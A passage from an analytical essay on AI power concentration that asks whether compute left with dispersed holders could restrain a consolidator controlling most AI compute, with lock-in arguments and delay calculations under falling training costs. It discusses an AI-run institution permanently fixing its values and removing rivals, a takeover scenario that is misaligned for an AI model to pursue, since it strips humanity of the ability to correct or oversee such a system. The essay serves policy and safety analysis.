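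The result could also be permanent. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that a sufficiently powerful institution run by advanced AI could pursue a fixed set of values for millions of years or longer. Human dictatorships have usually weakened when the dictator died or his successors changed their minds, but an AI system could store its goals exactly and copy them to new hardware. Whoever held the remaining compute would have to restrain such an institution before it removed its last rivals.

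Barnett and Scher worry about both outcomes. They rate the risk of a harmful lock-in as high if the United States races for unilateral control over AI, and as medium if governments halt AI together. But they are pessimistic about Buterin's defensive strategy, because biological weapons seem much easier to build than to defend against. A biological attack may require only a certain level of capability, regardless of how capable the government's models are, so dispersed models could threaten the public even if they were far too weak to restrain a government. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier 2025) describes the same tension as a narrow corridor between a despotic state with overwhelming powers of surveillance and a state too weak to govern citizens who have advanced AI.

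Barnett and Scher make one point that favors the dispersed holders. They say an American project that won the AI race would still face the separate challenge of turning its lead into a decisive advantage over other countries. A consolidator with 24 times as much compute would need time to build weapons, factories or surveillance systems with it. During that time, armies, courts and foreign governments would probably restrain it more than the dispersed holders could with their gaming cards.

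The arguments support a limited role for the residual compute. It can make people harder to rule by keeping them informed, helping them cooperate and making some systems harder to hack. The argument that it could also defeat or deter a consolidator's AI depends on a defensive advantage that nobody has demonstrated against an opponent with 10 to 46 times the compute.

### Do falling compute needs help the dispersed holders?

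Training a model to a given level gets cheaper every year. Pilz and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later Mosaic claimed to have matched it for a tenth of the price. That is about a threefold drop per year, which agrees with the estimate cited by Scher and colleagues that compute needs fall by two-thirds each year.

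Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of this progress. The access effect lets more people train a model of a given quality, while the performance effect lets everyone train a better model with the compute they already have. The second effect also applies to the largest owner. If both sides benefit equally, the smaller one reaches each level later by:

Delay = ln(ratio of compute) ÷ ln(yearly improvement)

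At a ratio of 24 and a threefold improvement per year, the delay is 2.9 years if the dispersed holders can pool all their machines for one training run. A hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would have 1/3,000 of the consolidator's stock, which makes the delay 7.3 years. Falling compute needs do not shorten this delay unless they start to fall faster.

Efficiency gains do help a hidden site with tasks that require only a fixed level of capability. The highest limit on a training run in the draft treaties that Koopmanschap and Barten compare is 10^27 FLOP, about twice the compute used to train Grok 4. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s, running at 30% of their 16-bit peak, would need almost 11 years to complete a run of that size. If compute needs fell by two-thirds each year, the same site could start three years from now and train an equally capable model in about 144 days. A consolidator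 using a tenth of its chips could complete the 10^27 FLOP run in 13 days today.

More efficient inference would also raise C, because models of a given quality would fit on cards with less memory. Buterin expects laptops to be able to do in five years what only a supercomputer can do now. This may hold for running a model, since the best models for a single gaming card were only 6 to 12 months behind the frontier in 2025. It seems far too optimistic for training. Threefold progress each year would cut the compute needed for training by a factor of 243 in five years, but 100,000 H100s are about 2 million times as fast as a laptop with 5% of an H100's speed.

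After a seizure, the consolidator would probably benefit more from further progress than everyone else. Part of past progress came from better chips, which only the consolidator would get if it controlled the factories. If it added 19 million H100-equivalents in a year, as the world did in the year to mid-2026, its compute advantage would grow from 24 times to 39 times. Better algorithms spread more easily, but Pilz and colleagues observe that leading developers publish fewer of their methods than they used to. If the consolidator's methods improved threefold each year and everyone else's only twofold, its effective advantage would grow by half each year, even without new chips.

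Performance ceilings are the main exception. Once the consolidator's models can translate text or explain a medicine as well as anyone needs, further progress lets weaker machines catch up on those tasks. Even then, the consolidator could run far more copies at higher speed, and Pilz and colleagues expect large owners of compute to use that advantage for defense. They had in mind responsible companies protecting the public from criminals with weaker models, but a consolidator could use the same advantage to protect itself from its opponents.
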